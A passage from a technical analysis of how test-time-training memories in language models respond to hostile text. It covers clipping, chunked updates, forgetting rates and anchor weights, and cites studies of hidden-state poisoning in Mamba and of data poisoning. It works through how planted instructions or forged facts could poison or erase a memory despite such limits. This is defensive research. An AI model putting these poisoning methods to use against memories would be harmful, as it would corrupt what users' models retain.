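| 3 billion | Momentum and Muon | 98.1 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 48.0 |

They describe Muon as consistently the best of the three, but this is truer of prediction loss than of these tests. In the smaller model, momentum alone was ahead at every length except the longest. Muon has a clear advantage in the larger model, but the table doesn't include plain gradient descent for that model.

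In tests with several keys, questions or values, the larger model averaged 48.8 per cent with Muon and 90.4 per cent with momentum alone at 4,000 tokens, but it did better with Muon at all longer lengths. The gap at 4,000 tokens may have little to do with the memory, because the model also has an attention window of 4,096 tokens, which covers nearly the whole text.

Muon lowered training speed from 4,900 to 4,300 tokens per second per processor. It made no significant difference to the loss in a video model, so Zhang and colleagues left it out of that model.

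Muon strengthens rare inputs that are unlike the text around them, such as a hidden item. This may explain the larger model's results, but the tests can't confirm it. If the explanation is right, the same mechanism would help the memory keep a planted instruction, though none of these tests used hostile text.

### What happens when the limits are removed

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) claim that layers like LaCT's act as a form of linear attention rather than as memories. To support this, they trained a version of LaCT with 760 million parameters and removed components one after another, without restoring any. The table shows perplexity on books at a length of 32,000 tokens, and image quality in decibels (higher is better) for a separate model that renders scenes from new viewpoints.

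| Cumulative change | Perplexity | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original LaCT | 16.43 | 25.94 |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 |
| Remove weight normalisation | 16.31 | 25.93 |
| Replace the network with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 |
| Remove per-token step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 |
| Remove Muon | 16.80 | 25.73 |

Removing weight normalisation raised perplexity by 0.38, or 2.4 per cent, but increased the layer's inference speed from 10.6 to 30.2 million tokens per second. The layer is faster because the memory becomes a running sum, which a processor can compute in parallel. When the weights are normalised after every update, the model has to compute the updates in order.

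Removing the per-token step sizes lowered perplexity by 0.11. NVIDIA, with which all five authors are affiliated, says on its project page that neither these step sizes nor weight normalisation is essential. The lower perplexity suggests that using a fixed step size, which no text can change, may not hurt performance. But the slow weights can still give important tokens larger writes by making their values longer, because with LaCT's loss a value ten times longer has the same effect as a step size ten times larger. Sun and colleagues, whose gate did improve perplexity, used a squared loss, where a longer value also changes the output that the memory is trained to return.

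Muon mattered most for language, where removing it raised perplexity by 0.83, or 5.2 per cent. Image quality hardly changed. The model already had no weight normalisation, so removing Muon took away the last control on the size of its updates. The effect might be smaller in the full LaCT model. The table gives only one figure per variant, so differences of about 0.1 could be due to chance.

The variant just before that last step is the most interesting for limiting influence. Its memory is a single matrix that adds up Muon updates, and with an inner-product loss the gradients do not depend on the matrix's current contents. Changing the text of one chunk therefore changes only one term of the sum. Each term can move the answer to a query of length 1 by at most about 1.2, so replacing one term with another can move it by at most about 2.4, immediately or at any later time. This bound assumes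 that the later keys and values stay the same, which would not be exactly true in a stack of layers. The variant had a perplexity of 15.97, against 16.43 for the original LaCT, so in this experiment a much simpler bound on influence did not worsen ordinary prediction.

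## Updating once per chunk of tokens

Like Yaad, most deep memories do not compute gradients one token after another. They compute every gradient in a chunk of b tokens from the weights that entered the chunk, and then combine the gradients into one update:

- token by token: Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ − ηⱼ∇ℓⱼ(Wⱼ₋₁)
- once per chunk: W_end = W_start − Σⱼ ηⱼ∇ℓⱼ(W_start)

Loo and colleagues call the chunk's gradients stale because no token's gradient reflects the writes of earlier tokens in the same chunk. A plain matrix memory such as DeltaNet's doesn't need this shortcut, because the unclipped delta rule can run in parallel without approximation.

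Large chunks are faster to process. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a chunk of 16 tokens allows at most 16 arithmetic operations for each byte the processor loads, while an H100, a common AI chip, can do about 290 in the time it takes to load one byte. They report that memories with small chunks often use less than 5 per cent of a processor's capacity, and that LaCT uses up to 70 per cent.

### Sums and averages

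In ordinary training, an odd example in a batch has little effect partly because the trainer averages the gradients. A chunk dilutes an outlier in the same way only if the memory also averages its gradients. The outlier in the running example makes a write of 5 on its own. In a chunk of 16 tokens, its write falls to 5/16 (about 0.31) if the memory averages the gradients, but stays at 5 if the memory sums them.

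Averaging also protects less than the outlier's reduced write of 0.31 suggests, because it shrinks an ordinary token's write too, from 0.5 to 0.03. The outlier's write is still ten times as large. The outer loop could cancel the dilution by learning step sizes sixteen times as large, unless a ceiling on step size prevents it. If an attacker supplies all sixteen tokens, averaging does not dilute the attack.

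Most published designs add the gradients up. The table includes E²-TTT, the design that *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* proposes.

| Design | Tokens per chunk | How it combines the gradients | When a read can first return the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers (Sun and colleagues) | 16 | sum | at the same token |
| In-Place TTT (Feng and colleagues) | 512 or 1,024 | sum | in the next chunk |
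| LaCT (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,048 or 4,096 for text | sum, then rescaled weights; the stronger version also applies Muon to the sum | in the next chunk |
| E²-TTT | 512 | weighted sum, then rescaled weights | in the next chunk |

Titans also sums its gradients, with momentum and forgetting added. The Falcon variant with a short window averages its gradients instead, but its step size grows when the keys point in different directions, which cancels the dilution from averaging.

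One advantage of a plain sum is that, within a single layer, each token's term depends only on that token and on W_start. A hostile token therefore changes only its own term and leaves its neighbours' terms in the chunk unchanged. Rescaling the weights or applying Muon removes this separation, because both operations act on the whole sum.

### Repeated tokens in one chunk

Stale gradients can make a memory less stable than the token-by-token rule. Suppose sixteen tokens in a row carry the same key, of length one, and the same value. With η = 0.5, the delta rule halves the residual each time, which leaves 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.000015, of it. In a summed chunk, all sixteen tokens see the original residual, and each one writes half of it. Together they write eight times the residual:

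new residual = (1 − 16 × 0.5) r = −7r

If the next chunk contains the same sixteen tokens, the error grows to 49 times its original size. A chunk of n identical tokens multiplies the error by 1 − nη‖k‖², so the memory is stable only if nη‖k‖² stays below 2. This is the single-token condition with η multiplied by n. At η = 0.5, four copies leave the error as large as it was. When the keys differ, the largest eigenvalue of the sum of ηkkᵀ over the chunk must stay below 2.

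Sun and colleagues cap the step size for their linear memory at 1, which is high by this standard. With their loss, unit keys and sixteen identical tokens, a plain matrix memory would need a step size below 1/16. The normalisation step in their memory changes this calculation, and the outer loop trains with b = 16 and can learn smaller steps. Neither is a guarantee for text that an attacker has written to be repetitive.

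Keys in a large chunk inevitably overlap. Even if 2,048 unit keys were spread perfectly over LaCT's 768 dimensions, the average eigenvalue of the summed kkᵀ would be about 2.7, so a squared loss with a step size of 1 for every token would be unstable on any text.

The residual causes the overshoot, so a matrix memory with an inner-product loss does not overshoot. In such a memory, sixteen copies add sixteen full writes under either rule. The chunk size in In-Place TTT therefore hardly affects what a single layer ends up storing, and mainly determines how soon later tokens can read it.

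### What later tokens can no longer correct

Chunking also changes what happens to a hostile write after it is made. Suppose all sixteen tokens in a chunk have the key (1, 0), for which the memory initially returns (1, 0). Fifteen have the ordinary value (1, 1) and one has the outlier's value (1, 10). The table gives the second component of the memory's output after the chunk, with η = 0.5.

| Rule | Sixteen ordinary tokens | Fifteen ordinary tokens and the outlier | Difference |
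|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token, outlier first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| Token by token, outlier last | 1.00 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| Chunk, summed | 8.00 | 12.50 | 4.50 |
| Chunk, averaged | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Chunk, solved jointly | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.53 |

Under the token-by-token rule, fifteen ordinary tokens after the outlier remove almost all of its influence. In a summed chunk they remove none of it, because their residuals are computed from the memory as it was before the outlier. The outlier therefore has the same influence anywhere in the chunk as it would have as the last token. Another chunk of sixteen ordinary tokens would multiply the difference by −7, increasing its size from 4.5 to 31.5.

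The last row of the table uses a rule that Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *DRAM*, developed for robots. Each camera frame produces many tokens at once, and the memory writes them together by finding the matrix W that minimises

½‖W − W_start‖² + ½ Σᵢ wᵢ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖²

The first term keeps W close to its old value, and the second makes it fit all the new pairs. The weight w equals β/(1 − β), where β is the strength of a single write. With n copies of one pair, the joint write closes a share nw/(1 + nw) of the gap between the memory's answer and the value. This share is always below 1, so the memory cannot overshoot. For sixteen copies at β = 0.5, the share is 16/17.

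The joint write removes the instability but does not limit the size of values. An outlier whose direction no other token shares still produces a write of 5. Zhao and colleagues also mention SANA-WM, a video model that multiplies each key by 1/√U. If U is the number of tokens in a frame, then in a 16-token frame, sixteen copies would halve the residual, as one copy does in the delta rule. A lone outlier's write would shrink from 5 to about 1.25.

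The joint write ignores the order of tokens within a frame. This is useful for robots because the patches of an image have no order in time, but text is ordered. If a document corrects a meeting's date forty tokens after first giving it, the delta rule gives more weight to the correction. A summed or jointly solved chunk weights both dates equally if their step sizes are equal, so the memory stores a blend. This blending also weakens a forged correction if it falls in the same chunk as the original.

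### Clipping each token or the whole chunk

A memory can clip each token's gradient before adding it to the chunk's sum, or clip the sum itself. If a chunk contains fifteen ordinary gradients of length 1 and one outlier of length 10, all at right angles to one another, their sum has length √(15 + 100), or about 10.7. Clipping that sum to length 1 divides the ordinary tokens' contributions by about 10.7, along with the outlier's.

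| What the model clips | Ordinary token | Outlier | Largest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| Each token, at 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| The whole chunk, at 1 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Each token at 1, then the chunk at 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Part of the reduction would happen without the outlier, because the sum of sixteen ordinary gradients has length 4 and clipping reduces each one to 0.25. The outlier lowers this to 0.09 and makes up most of the allowed update. An outlier of length 1,000 would reduce each ordinary token's share to 0.001. When the whole chunk is clipped together, an attacker can therefore use one very large gradient to stop the memory from learning almost anything else in that chunk.

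Clipping once per chunk limits the effect of long passages much more tightly than clipping each token. Suppose a hostile page has 2,000 tokens, η is 0.5 and c is 1. If the model clips each token, the page can move the weights by up to 1,000. If it clips whole chunks of 1,000 tokens, the page spans at most three chunks and can move the weights by at most 1.5. Feng and colleagues clipped per chunk with Qwen3-4B.

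The two kinds of clipping work well together, as the last row of the table shows. The limit on each token prevents one outlier from dominating the update, and the limit on the sum restricts the total change when many tokens push in the same direction. The threshold for the sum needs some care because the sum's length grows with √b when the gradients are at right angles and with b when they point in the same direction. A threshold that suits varied text will therefore clip repetitive text heavily.

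### Evidence from speech recognition

The closest measured comparison to this choice comes from ordinary training. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Wang, Thakkar and Mathews, 2023) tested how well clipping keeps speech recognisers from memorising individual recordings. The researchers generated recordings of seven random words, sped up to four times normal speed. A model not trained on such recordings got nearly every character wrong, so a correct transcript was a sign of memorisation. They added each recording to the fine-tuning data between one and sixteen times, then ranked the model's error on it against the model's errors on 20,000 similar recordings that were not in its training data.

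The exposure measure is about 1 when a recording ranks in the middle of the unseen ones and about 14 when it ranks above all of them. Without clipping, exposure in the larger model almost always reached the maximum for recordings that occurred sixteen times. When the trainer clipped each example's gradient, exposure fell to around 1 at every level of repetition.

Clipping each example is slow, so Wang and colleagues also tried clipping the average gradient of the four examples on each processor core. This protected the model nearly as well as clipping each example against recordings that occurred a few times, but less well against those that occurred often. They also report, without giving figures, that the protection weakens as the number of examples per core grows. The table shows the computing resources each method used.

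| Model | Clipping | Word error rate | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | none | 4.44% | 2.50 |
| 300 million parameters | each example | 4.95% | 1.74 |
| 300 million parameters | each core's average | 4.57% | 2.55 |
| 600 million parameters | none | 4.00% | 2.03 |
| 600 million parameters | each example | 4.09% | 0.95 |
| 600 million parameters | each core's average | 3.87% | 1.96 |

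Larger groups protect less because there are fewer clipped gradients to average, and an example that dominates its group can use nearly the whole threshold c. With groups of four, there are a quarter as many clipped gradients as when each example is clipped separately, so at the same threshold that example can have up to four times the influence. The same reasoning suggests that chunk-level clipping allows a hostile token more influence as chunks get larger, provided the threshold grows with the chunk.

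The experiment differs from an attack on a test-time memory because it concerns slow weights over 20,000 training steps, and because nobody designed the recordings to do harm or to stay below the threshold. The loss of speed would also be smaller for a linear memory.

### What chunk size costs

Sun and colleagues measured the largest effect of chunk size on language modeling. In a model with 125 million parameters, reducing the chunk size b from 2,048 to 16 tokens lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. The sequences had 2,048 tokens, so at the larger setting each sequence was one chunk and every gradient was computed at the initial weights. This is a comparison of many updates with one, so it is weak evidence about the difference between, say, 16 and 512. In a separate sweep, perplexity kept falling as chunks got smaller. Sun and colleagues had expected that very small chunks might make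 the updates too noisy, but saw no sign of this. They chose 16 as a compromise between perplexity and speed.

LaCT's chunks range from 2,048 tokens to about a million. The largest are used for rendering a scene from new viewpoints, where all the tokens from up to 128 photographs form one chunk. The photographs have no natural order, and on this task a linear memory updated in large chunks did better than a token-by-token model with a state of the same size.

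LaCT's large chunks worked less well on text. With a linear memory of equal size, LaCT did worse than gated linear attention, a token-by-token design with learned forgetting. It overtook gated linear attention only when it used Muon and a nonlinear memory six times as large. Both models had the same attention over recent tokens, so the comparison is fair in that respect. These results suggest that large chunks do hurt performance on language, but that their speed can make a bigger memory practical, which more than makes up for the loss.

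Feng and colleagues varied the chunk size of In-Place TTT in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Chunks of 512 and 1,024 tokens did best on RULER's long-context tests, and 1,024 was more efficient. Smaller chunks did worse, unlike in Sun and colleagues' experiments. In-Place TTT keeps its attention layers and has no residual in its gradient, so it benefits less from small chunks, but this does not explain why they make its results worse.

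In E²-TTT with 340 million parameters, reducing the chunk size from 1,024 to 512 tokens lowered perplexity only from 25.6 to 25.5 on Wikipedia text, and from 26.2 to 25.0 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Chunk size therefore appears to matter little for ordinary prediction between 500 and 1,000 tokens, and a designer could choose it partly for security without losing much prediction quality.

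### Recovering token-level updates

Two designs from 2026 try to keep the speed of chunked updates while restoring some of what they discard. E²-TTT gives each token its own step size, momentum and forgetting rate again. These are single numbers that do not depend on W, so the model can compute in advance how much weight each gradient will have at the end of the chunk, then add the weighted gradients in one operation. The result matches a step-by-step calculation to within two parts in a million over 128 chunks. But that calculation also computes every gradient using the value of W at the start of the chunk, so repeated tokens with a squared loss can still cause overshoot.

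Momentum within a chunk gives early tokens more weight than late ones. E²-TTT limits the step size to 0.01, but the first gradient in a 512-token chunk can contribute again at every step. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* derives a worst-case weight of 0.01 × 512 = 5.12 for one token, while the last token's weight is at most 0.01. This worst case requires momentum and retention very close to 1. With the momentum gate at the middle of its range, the momentum factor is about 0.979 per token and the first token's weight is closer to 0.47, which is still 47 times the step-size limit. The 5.12 figure also covers only the token's effect on the memory's weights at the end of the chunk, and the remaining momentum keeps adding to those weights afterward.

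Coarser updates can make a memory much worse at recall with little change in average measures such as perplexity. In a version with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing each token's momentum and forgetting rate with the chunk's average hardly changed perplexity, but accuracy at finding one planted item in 2,000 tokens fell from 95.6 to 25.2 per cent. Averaging alone may not be the cause, because a closely matched model with LaCT's update rule, which also averages momentum, scored 99.8 per cent at that length. At 16,000 tokens, the matched model never found the item, while E²-TTT found it 93.6 per cent of the time.

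ParaTTT addresses the stale gradients directly. It first estimates the hidden layer's gradients for all tokens, then computes the sequence of weights those gradients would produce and uses those weights to improve the estimate. Each round runs in parallel over the text. The memory's last layer follows the exact delta rule for the features it receives, so later tokens can again correct earlier ones, and repetition no longer causes overshoot in that layer.

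In a test on a randomly initialised memory with 4,096 tokens, two rounds were as accurate as chunks of about five tokens and took 1/32 of the time. A full model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast as one with the two-layer memory of Sun and colleagues, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 25.5, compared with 26.1. One of its layers still takes 4.7 times as long as a layer of Gated DeltaNet, which uses a linear memory.

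ParaTTT uses the approximation only when it reads a prompt, and updates the memory exactly, token by token, when it generates text. The same passage can therefore change the memory somewhat differently depending on whether the model reads or generates it. Loo and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely on sequences of 512 tokens but less closely on longer documents, where extra rounds only partly closed the gap. A measurement of one passage's influence should use the update method that would apply to the passage in practice, which for a fetched web page is the approximate one.

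### Attention reads the token first

LaCT, In-Place TTT and E²-TTT can't read what they write to memory until the next chunk, so they rely on attention to connect tokens within a chunk. Without its attention branch, E²-TTT never retrieved the item planted in the text, even when the text was only 2,000 tokens long. When Loo and colleagues trained LaCT without attention, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 463, compared with 25 to 27 for the other models of that size.

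A hostile token can therefore affect later tokens through attention before it can affect them through the memory. Suppose a planted instruction is at position 100 of a 2,048-token chunk and the user's question is at position 1,500. Attention connects the two directly, while the memory still holds only what came before the chunk, so no limit on the memory's update can affect this answer. From position 2,049, the memory can also return what it stored from the instruction. About a hundred tokens later, the instruction leaves LaCT's attention window, but in the Qwen3-4B version of In-Place TTT, which keeps full attention, it stays visible for the rest of the context.

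Attention also spreads the hostile instruction to other tokens' writes, because later tokens in the chunk that attend to it carry some of its content into their writes in higher layers. Per-token clipping still limits each of these writes, but the instruction may have altered almost two thousand of them. Summing over a chunk keeps tokens' writes separate within one layer, but not across the whole model.

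A test question in the same chunk as the hostile passage measures only attention. To measure the memory, the tester has to place the question after the chunk ends and outside the attention window. If attention covers the whole context, the tester can instead compare the run with one in which η is zero for the passage, although later tokens can still write to memory what they picked up from the passage through attention.

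## What a limit on one write leaves open

Step-size ceilings, clipping and normalised updates all restrict what one token or chunk can do to the fast weights. It is tempting to conclude that a memory with such a limit is robust to hostile text, but that conclusion needs three premises:

1. Text does harm only if it changes the memory a lot.
2. The limit covers every way in which text can change the memory.
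3. Few of the tokens that the model reads are hostile.

Each of these three assumptions fails in realistic cases. If all three were true, a few capped writes would add up to a small and harmless change.

### False facts of ordinary size

The first premise failed for the faint association that a write of 0.05 mostly replaced, and it can also fail for a strong one. Suppose the value (1, 0) stands for Tuesday and (0, 1) for Thursday, and the memory returns (1, 0) for a meeting's key, which has length one. A forged notice then writes (0, 1) to the same key with η = 0.5.

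| | No clipping | Clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forged notice | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| After one write | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.65, 0.35) |
| After two writes | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.32, 0.68) |

In both cases the answer is closer to Thursday after two writes. Clipping makes little difference because the residual's length is only 1.41 at the start and 0.91 after the first write. With a threshold of 0.1, the forged notice and a genuine correction would each need 15 writes to bring the answer closer to Thursday.

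### The price of repetition

Clipping is more effective against extreme values. In the running example, the outlier's residual has length 10. Without clipping, each repetition of the outlier halves the residual, so four writes bring it below 1. With clipping at c = 1, each repetition shortens it by only 0.5, so reaching 1 takes 18 writes.

The gap widens for more extreme targets, because the number of writes grows with the logarithm of the distance without clipping and with the distance itself with clipping. A residual of 1,000 would take 10 unclipped writes or 1,998 clipped ones. But an attacker may not need to go that far if the model rescales what it reads, because then only the direction of the answer matters. Two clipped writes turn it by 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and six turn it by 72 degrees.

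An attacker can easily fit 18 tokens into a web page of thousands, and the tokens don't have to be identical. If a paraphrase produces a key whose cosine with the original key is 0.8, a clipped write to the paraphrase's key still moves the original answer by 0.4. If the model clips once per chunk instead, the attacker needs 18 chunks, or about 18,000 tokens at 1,000 tokens per chunk.

### How far capped writes can add up

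Let s be the largest write the limit allows, which is ηc for a clipped gradient. Without forgetting, n writes can change the memory by at most ns, and they reach this total only if they all push in the same direction.

With a constant forgetting rate α, older writes fade geometrically, so everything that hostile text has added is at most

s + s(1 − α) + s(1 − α)² + … = s/α

however long the text is. The table applies both bounds to a page of 2,000 tokens with s = 0.5. Its last column counts only the loss from forgetting and leaves out any overwriting.

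| Forgetting rate α | Most that the page can add | Share of the earlier memory left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 432 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 50 | practically nothing |

Forgetting limits the total, but only by discarding old content, including whatever the user wrote before the page. The page can also get close to the limit with little text. At α = 0.01, it can reach half the limit in 69 tokens.

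With a squared loss, the residual shrinks as the memory approaches its target, so a page can approach these totals only by using extremely long values. Capping the length of values therefore helps more here than lowering s. Halving s halves both the most the page can add and the most the user's own text could have added before it.

### Evidence from poisoned training

The third premise, that hostile inputs are few, also matters in differential privacy. A learner is ε-differentially private if replacing one training item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Replacing k items one after another multiplies k such factors, so the bound for the whole group weakens to e^(kε), a property known as group privacy.

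Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used differential privacy to bound what an attacker can achieve. They measure an attack by the attacker's expected loss, for example the average squared distance between the learned model and the model the attacker wants. Poisoning k items can't reduce this loss below e^(−kε) times its original value. To reduce it to a tenth, an attacker must poison at least 24 items if ε is 0.1, or at least 3 if ε is 1.

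Ma and colleagues also built attacks that adjust the poisoned items by gradient descent while keeping each item's features within a length of 1, so no item was unusually large. With ε = 0.1 and 317 training points, poisoning 10 points was not enough to bring the attacker much closer to the goal. With ε = 1 and data on 1,598 wines, poisoning 100 was enough to push the predicted quality of a poor wine towards a high score. The attacks did not reach the theoretical limit, and the researchers attribute the gap either to a loose bound or to attacks that could be stronger.

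A memory that only clips has no such ε, but replacing one item at a time still gives a bound. The earlier bound of 2ηc for replacing one token in a linear memory becomes 2nηc for n tokens.

Distributed training is a closer parallel, because the attack there also builds up over time. Many computers, called workers, send gradients to a server, and some workers may be hostile. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies attackers who hide a small push inside the normal noise of honest gradients. Even if the server limits their influence well in every round, the pushes accumulate because they all point the same way.

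They prove that this defeats any rule that doesn't track workers across rounds. Let δ be the share of hostile workers, σ² the variance of the honest gradients and γ the curvature of a strongly convex loss. With enough workers, the error on some problems stays at least on the order of δσ²/γ, however long training continues.

The remedy has two parts. The server clips each worker's distance from the previous round's combined update, and each worker sends a running average of its own gradients. If honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the hidden push is 0.3, averaging over about 100 rounds reduces the noise to about 0.1 and leaves the push unchanged, so it stands out. In an image-classification test with 25 workers, 5 of them hostile, every robust rule, including the new clipping rule, lost accuracy to such an attack without the running averages. With them, the clipping rule came very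 close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

The remedy works only if the hostile workers stay the same from round to round. If they could change each round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studies this problem. The update rule of a test-time memory has even less information, because it has no record of who wrote each token. Momentum in Titans is also a running average, but it mixes tokens from all sources, so it carries the effect of a hostile token into later updates instead of exposing it. The software around the model usually has a record of where a fetched page begins and ends, so it could limit the total change from the whole page. That limit would be harder to evade by repetition than a limit on each token.

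### Changes that gradient clipping does not cover

The second premise depends on where in the update the limit is applied. Clipping the gradient in the Titans update does not apply the limit to momentum or forgetting.

Momentum multiplies a gradient's total contribution by 1/(1 − μ), which is 10 at μ = 0.9. A hostile passage can also build up momentum that keeps changing the memory after the passage ends. With η = 0.5 and c = 1, the step Sₜ can grow to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and 22 tokens with gradients in the same direction bring it to 4.5. If Sₜ is 5 when the passage ends, momentum can change the memory by up to another 45 while the model reads harmless text. Clipping Sₜ itself at 0.5 reduces this later change to at most 4.5, which is still nine times the limit on a single step.

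The slow weights can limit how long past surprise keeps changing the memory. Behrouz and colleagues compute μ from each token partly so that the memory can drop past surprise when the context changes. A trained model might therefore set μ near zero at the end of a fetched page, but an attacker who controls that part of the page would try to prevent this.

Forgetting doesn't use the gradient, so clipping can't limit it. If the slow weights set α to 0.5 for each of six hostile tokens, only 1.6 per cent of the earlier memory remains. Capping α at 0.01 would limit the loss from six tokens to 6 per cent, but a page of 2,000 tokens could still erase almost all of the memory.

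### Hidden-state poisoning in Mamba models

Researchers have measured this kind of erasure in Mamba, which has no gradient-based write. Its recurrent state h changes according to

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where Aₜ determines how much of the old state remains and Bₜ how strongly the new input enters. The model computes both from the current token. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* shows that if every token in a short sequence shrinks the old state to at most a fraction ρ, then L tokens leave at most ρᴸ of it. A simple search confirmed how quickly this happens. For each of six positions, it tried 1,000 random tokens and kept the one that best displaced the earlier content. After the best sequence, the first layer's state was almost the same whether or not a text had come before it, with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

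The main experiment tested whether the models also lost facts. It used 120 abstracts of scientific papers, each with two true-or-false questions. The model read one target abstract, then a short hostile passage, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions. The researchers wrote seven hostile passages in ordinary language, without access to the model's weights. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

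| Model | Type | Score without attack | Average over seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | recurrent | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | mostly Mamba layers, some attention | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mamba's score fell by 62 per cent on average. Its starting score was low, but five of the seven passages reduced accuracy significantly, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Pythia, which had the same size and training data as Mamba, scored too close to chance to be informative. SmolLM3 is the better comparison, but it is instruction-tuned, and the researchers knew of no similar Mamba model to compare it with.

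Mamba's score may have dropped partly because the model was following a request to forget. To check this, the researchers compared two passages with the same structure. The one stating that the earlier content had been deleted lowered the score by 7.5 points, but the one stating that it had been kept still lowered it by 5.4 points, so most of the effect didn't depend on such a request. The seven passages lowered the newer Mamba-2's score less, but a targeted search found others that reduced it to zero.

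Jamba's attention layers can look back at the original text, which probably explains why the seven passages did not affect it. It was more vulnerable in a second test, which used an injected instruction meant to replace the model's task. Putting a similar hostile passage before the instruction raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74. In two Llama models, both pure Transformers, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.51 for the smaller and fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for the larger. The researchers attribute Jamba's larger increase to its recurrent state, but the increase in the smaller Llama suggests that part of the effect comes from ordinary persuasion.

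This doesn't show that clipping fails in a gradient-based memory, because Mamba has no gradients to clip. But Titans also computes its forgetting rate from the text, so it has a similar vulnerability, and testers should check the forgetting rate separately from the size of writes.

### A bounded memory can still drift

Some designs, such as LaCT with its normalised weights, limit the size of the whole memory. They can still allow large drift, which is the distance between the current memory and an earlier reference point. A memory whose norm can't exceed R can drift by as much as 2R.

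Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, gives a clear example. The language model in this study contains a large pretrained table, and each combination of two or three tokens selects certain rows of it. Instead of changing the table, a small trained network writes corrections to a separate patch, which the model adds to the rows when it reads them. Each write to a row's patch Δ has the form

Δ ← (1 − w)Δ + wv

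with w between 0 and 1 and v an average of the new target values. The result lies between the old patch and the targets, so a patch that starts at zero can never be longer than the longest target.

The proof doesn't relate that length to the size of the original row. Wu wrote 35,000 short training examples into the patch. All of them contained the same piece of formatting, which selected the same eight rows each time. Within the first 5,000 writes, the patches on these rows grew to between 4 and 12 times the length of the original rows, then changed little. On unrelated mathematics questions that contained the same formatting, the model's internal representations at the second layer differed from their original values by 188 per cent.

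Clearing the eight rows reduced that figure to 2.9 per cent. It also removed nearly all of the patch's improvement in predicting the answers to those questions, so the drift was not purely harmful. The examples were harmless, but the result suggests that an attacker could use text that repeats common formatting to affect many unrelated inputs through a few rows.

The property that keeps a delta-rule memory stable can also cause drift. Hartl and colleagues prove for their Kronecker rule that, with independent inputs from one distribution and a fixed step size, the average memory converges to the least-squares fit of the associations in the text. The influence of the starting memory fades geometrically. The same calculation applies to the average memory under the ordinary delta rule. If 64-dimensional keys of length one are spread evenly over all directions and η is 0.5, each token keeps on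 average 1 − 0.5/64, or 99.2 per cent, of what remains of the starting memory. After 500 tokens, 2 per cent is left. The memory stays bounded, but it now reflects the 500 tokens, whoever wrote them. Clipping at 1 would not slow this much if values and answers have length one, because no residual is then longer than 2 and clipping at most halves an update.

### Overwriting and adding

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of updating the memory of agents that play simple games. The agents carry four summary vectors. Every 32 steps, a Transformer computes new vectors, and the model either replaces the old ones with them or adds them to the old ones. Replacing the vectors keeps the summary within a fixed bound for any number of steps, but the bound for the additive version grows with every write.

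In a maze game, the two versions reached 80 and 76 per cent of the goals over the 500 steps used in training. The table shows how many goals each reached in 500 steps near the end of 4,000-step runs.

| Situation | Replacing | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Same maze throughout | 26.6 | 5.0 |
| New maze every 1,000 steps | 23.0 | 0.4 |

The additive summary drifted in one direction and became tens of times longer than the other version's summary, without any attacker. Clearing it before each new attempt prevented the decline in performance, so the accumulated contents caused it. In another game with an unchanged layout, the two versions did about equally well. Accumulation is therefore not always harmful, but when it is, a short test can miss the harm completely.

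Replacing the contents prevents this growth but makes the summary easier to change all at once. When the researchers swapped in a summary from a different task, the agent's behaviour shifted towards that task. A hostile passage that controlled one rewrite could in principle have a similar effect, even if the summary stayed within its bound.

### Anchor weights

A limit on cumulative change has to compare the memory with some reference. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, add such a reference to LaCT, in the form of a second set of weights called anchor weights. After each chunk's normal update has produced the weights W′, the model pulls them part of the way back towards the anchor W*:

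W ← W′ − λF ⊙ (W′ − W*)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and λ sets the overall strength of the pull. F contains an importance estimate for each weight, based on how much that weight changed in earlier chunks. The model pulls important weights back more strongly.

How much this limits an attacker depends on whether the anchor stays fixed or follows the memory. Suppose every weight is pulled 10 per cent of the way back to the anchor after each chunk, and hostile text pushes the memory by 0.5 in the same direction with every chunk. With a fixed anchor, the memory stops moving at a distance of 4.5, where the pull cancels the push. Forgetting works the same way, except that it pulls the memory towards zero instead of the anchor. If the anchor follows the memory, the memory keeps moving. The table assumes a moving-average anchor that takes 10 per cent of its value from the new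 weights after each chunk, and it ignores LaCT's weight normalisation. The last column shows the image quality, in decibels, that Ma, Yu and colleagues measured with four chunks.

| Anchor | Long-run movement per chunk under a steady push | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 26.9 |
| Reset at every chunk | 0.45 | 27.0 |
| Moving average | 0.24 | 29.9 |
| Fixed at the starting weights | 0, after moving 4.5 in total | 28.3 |

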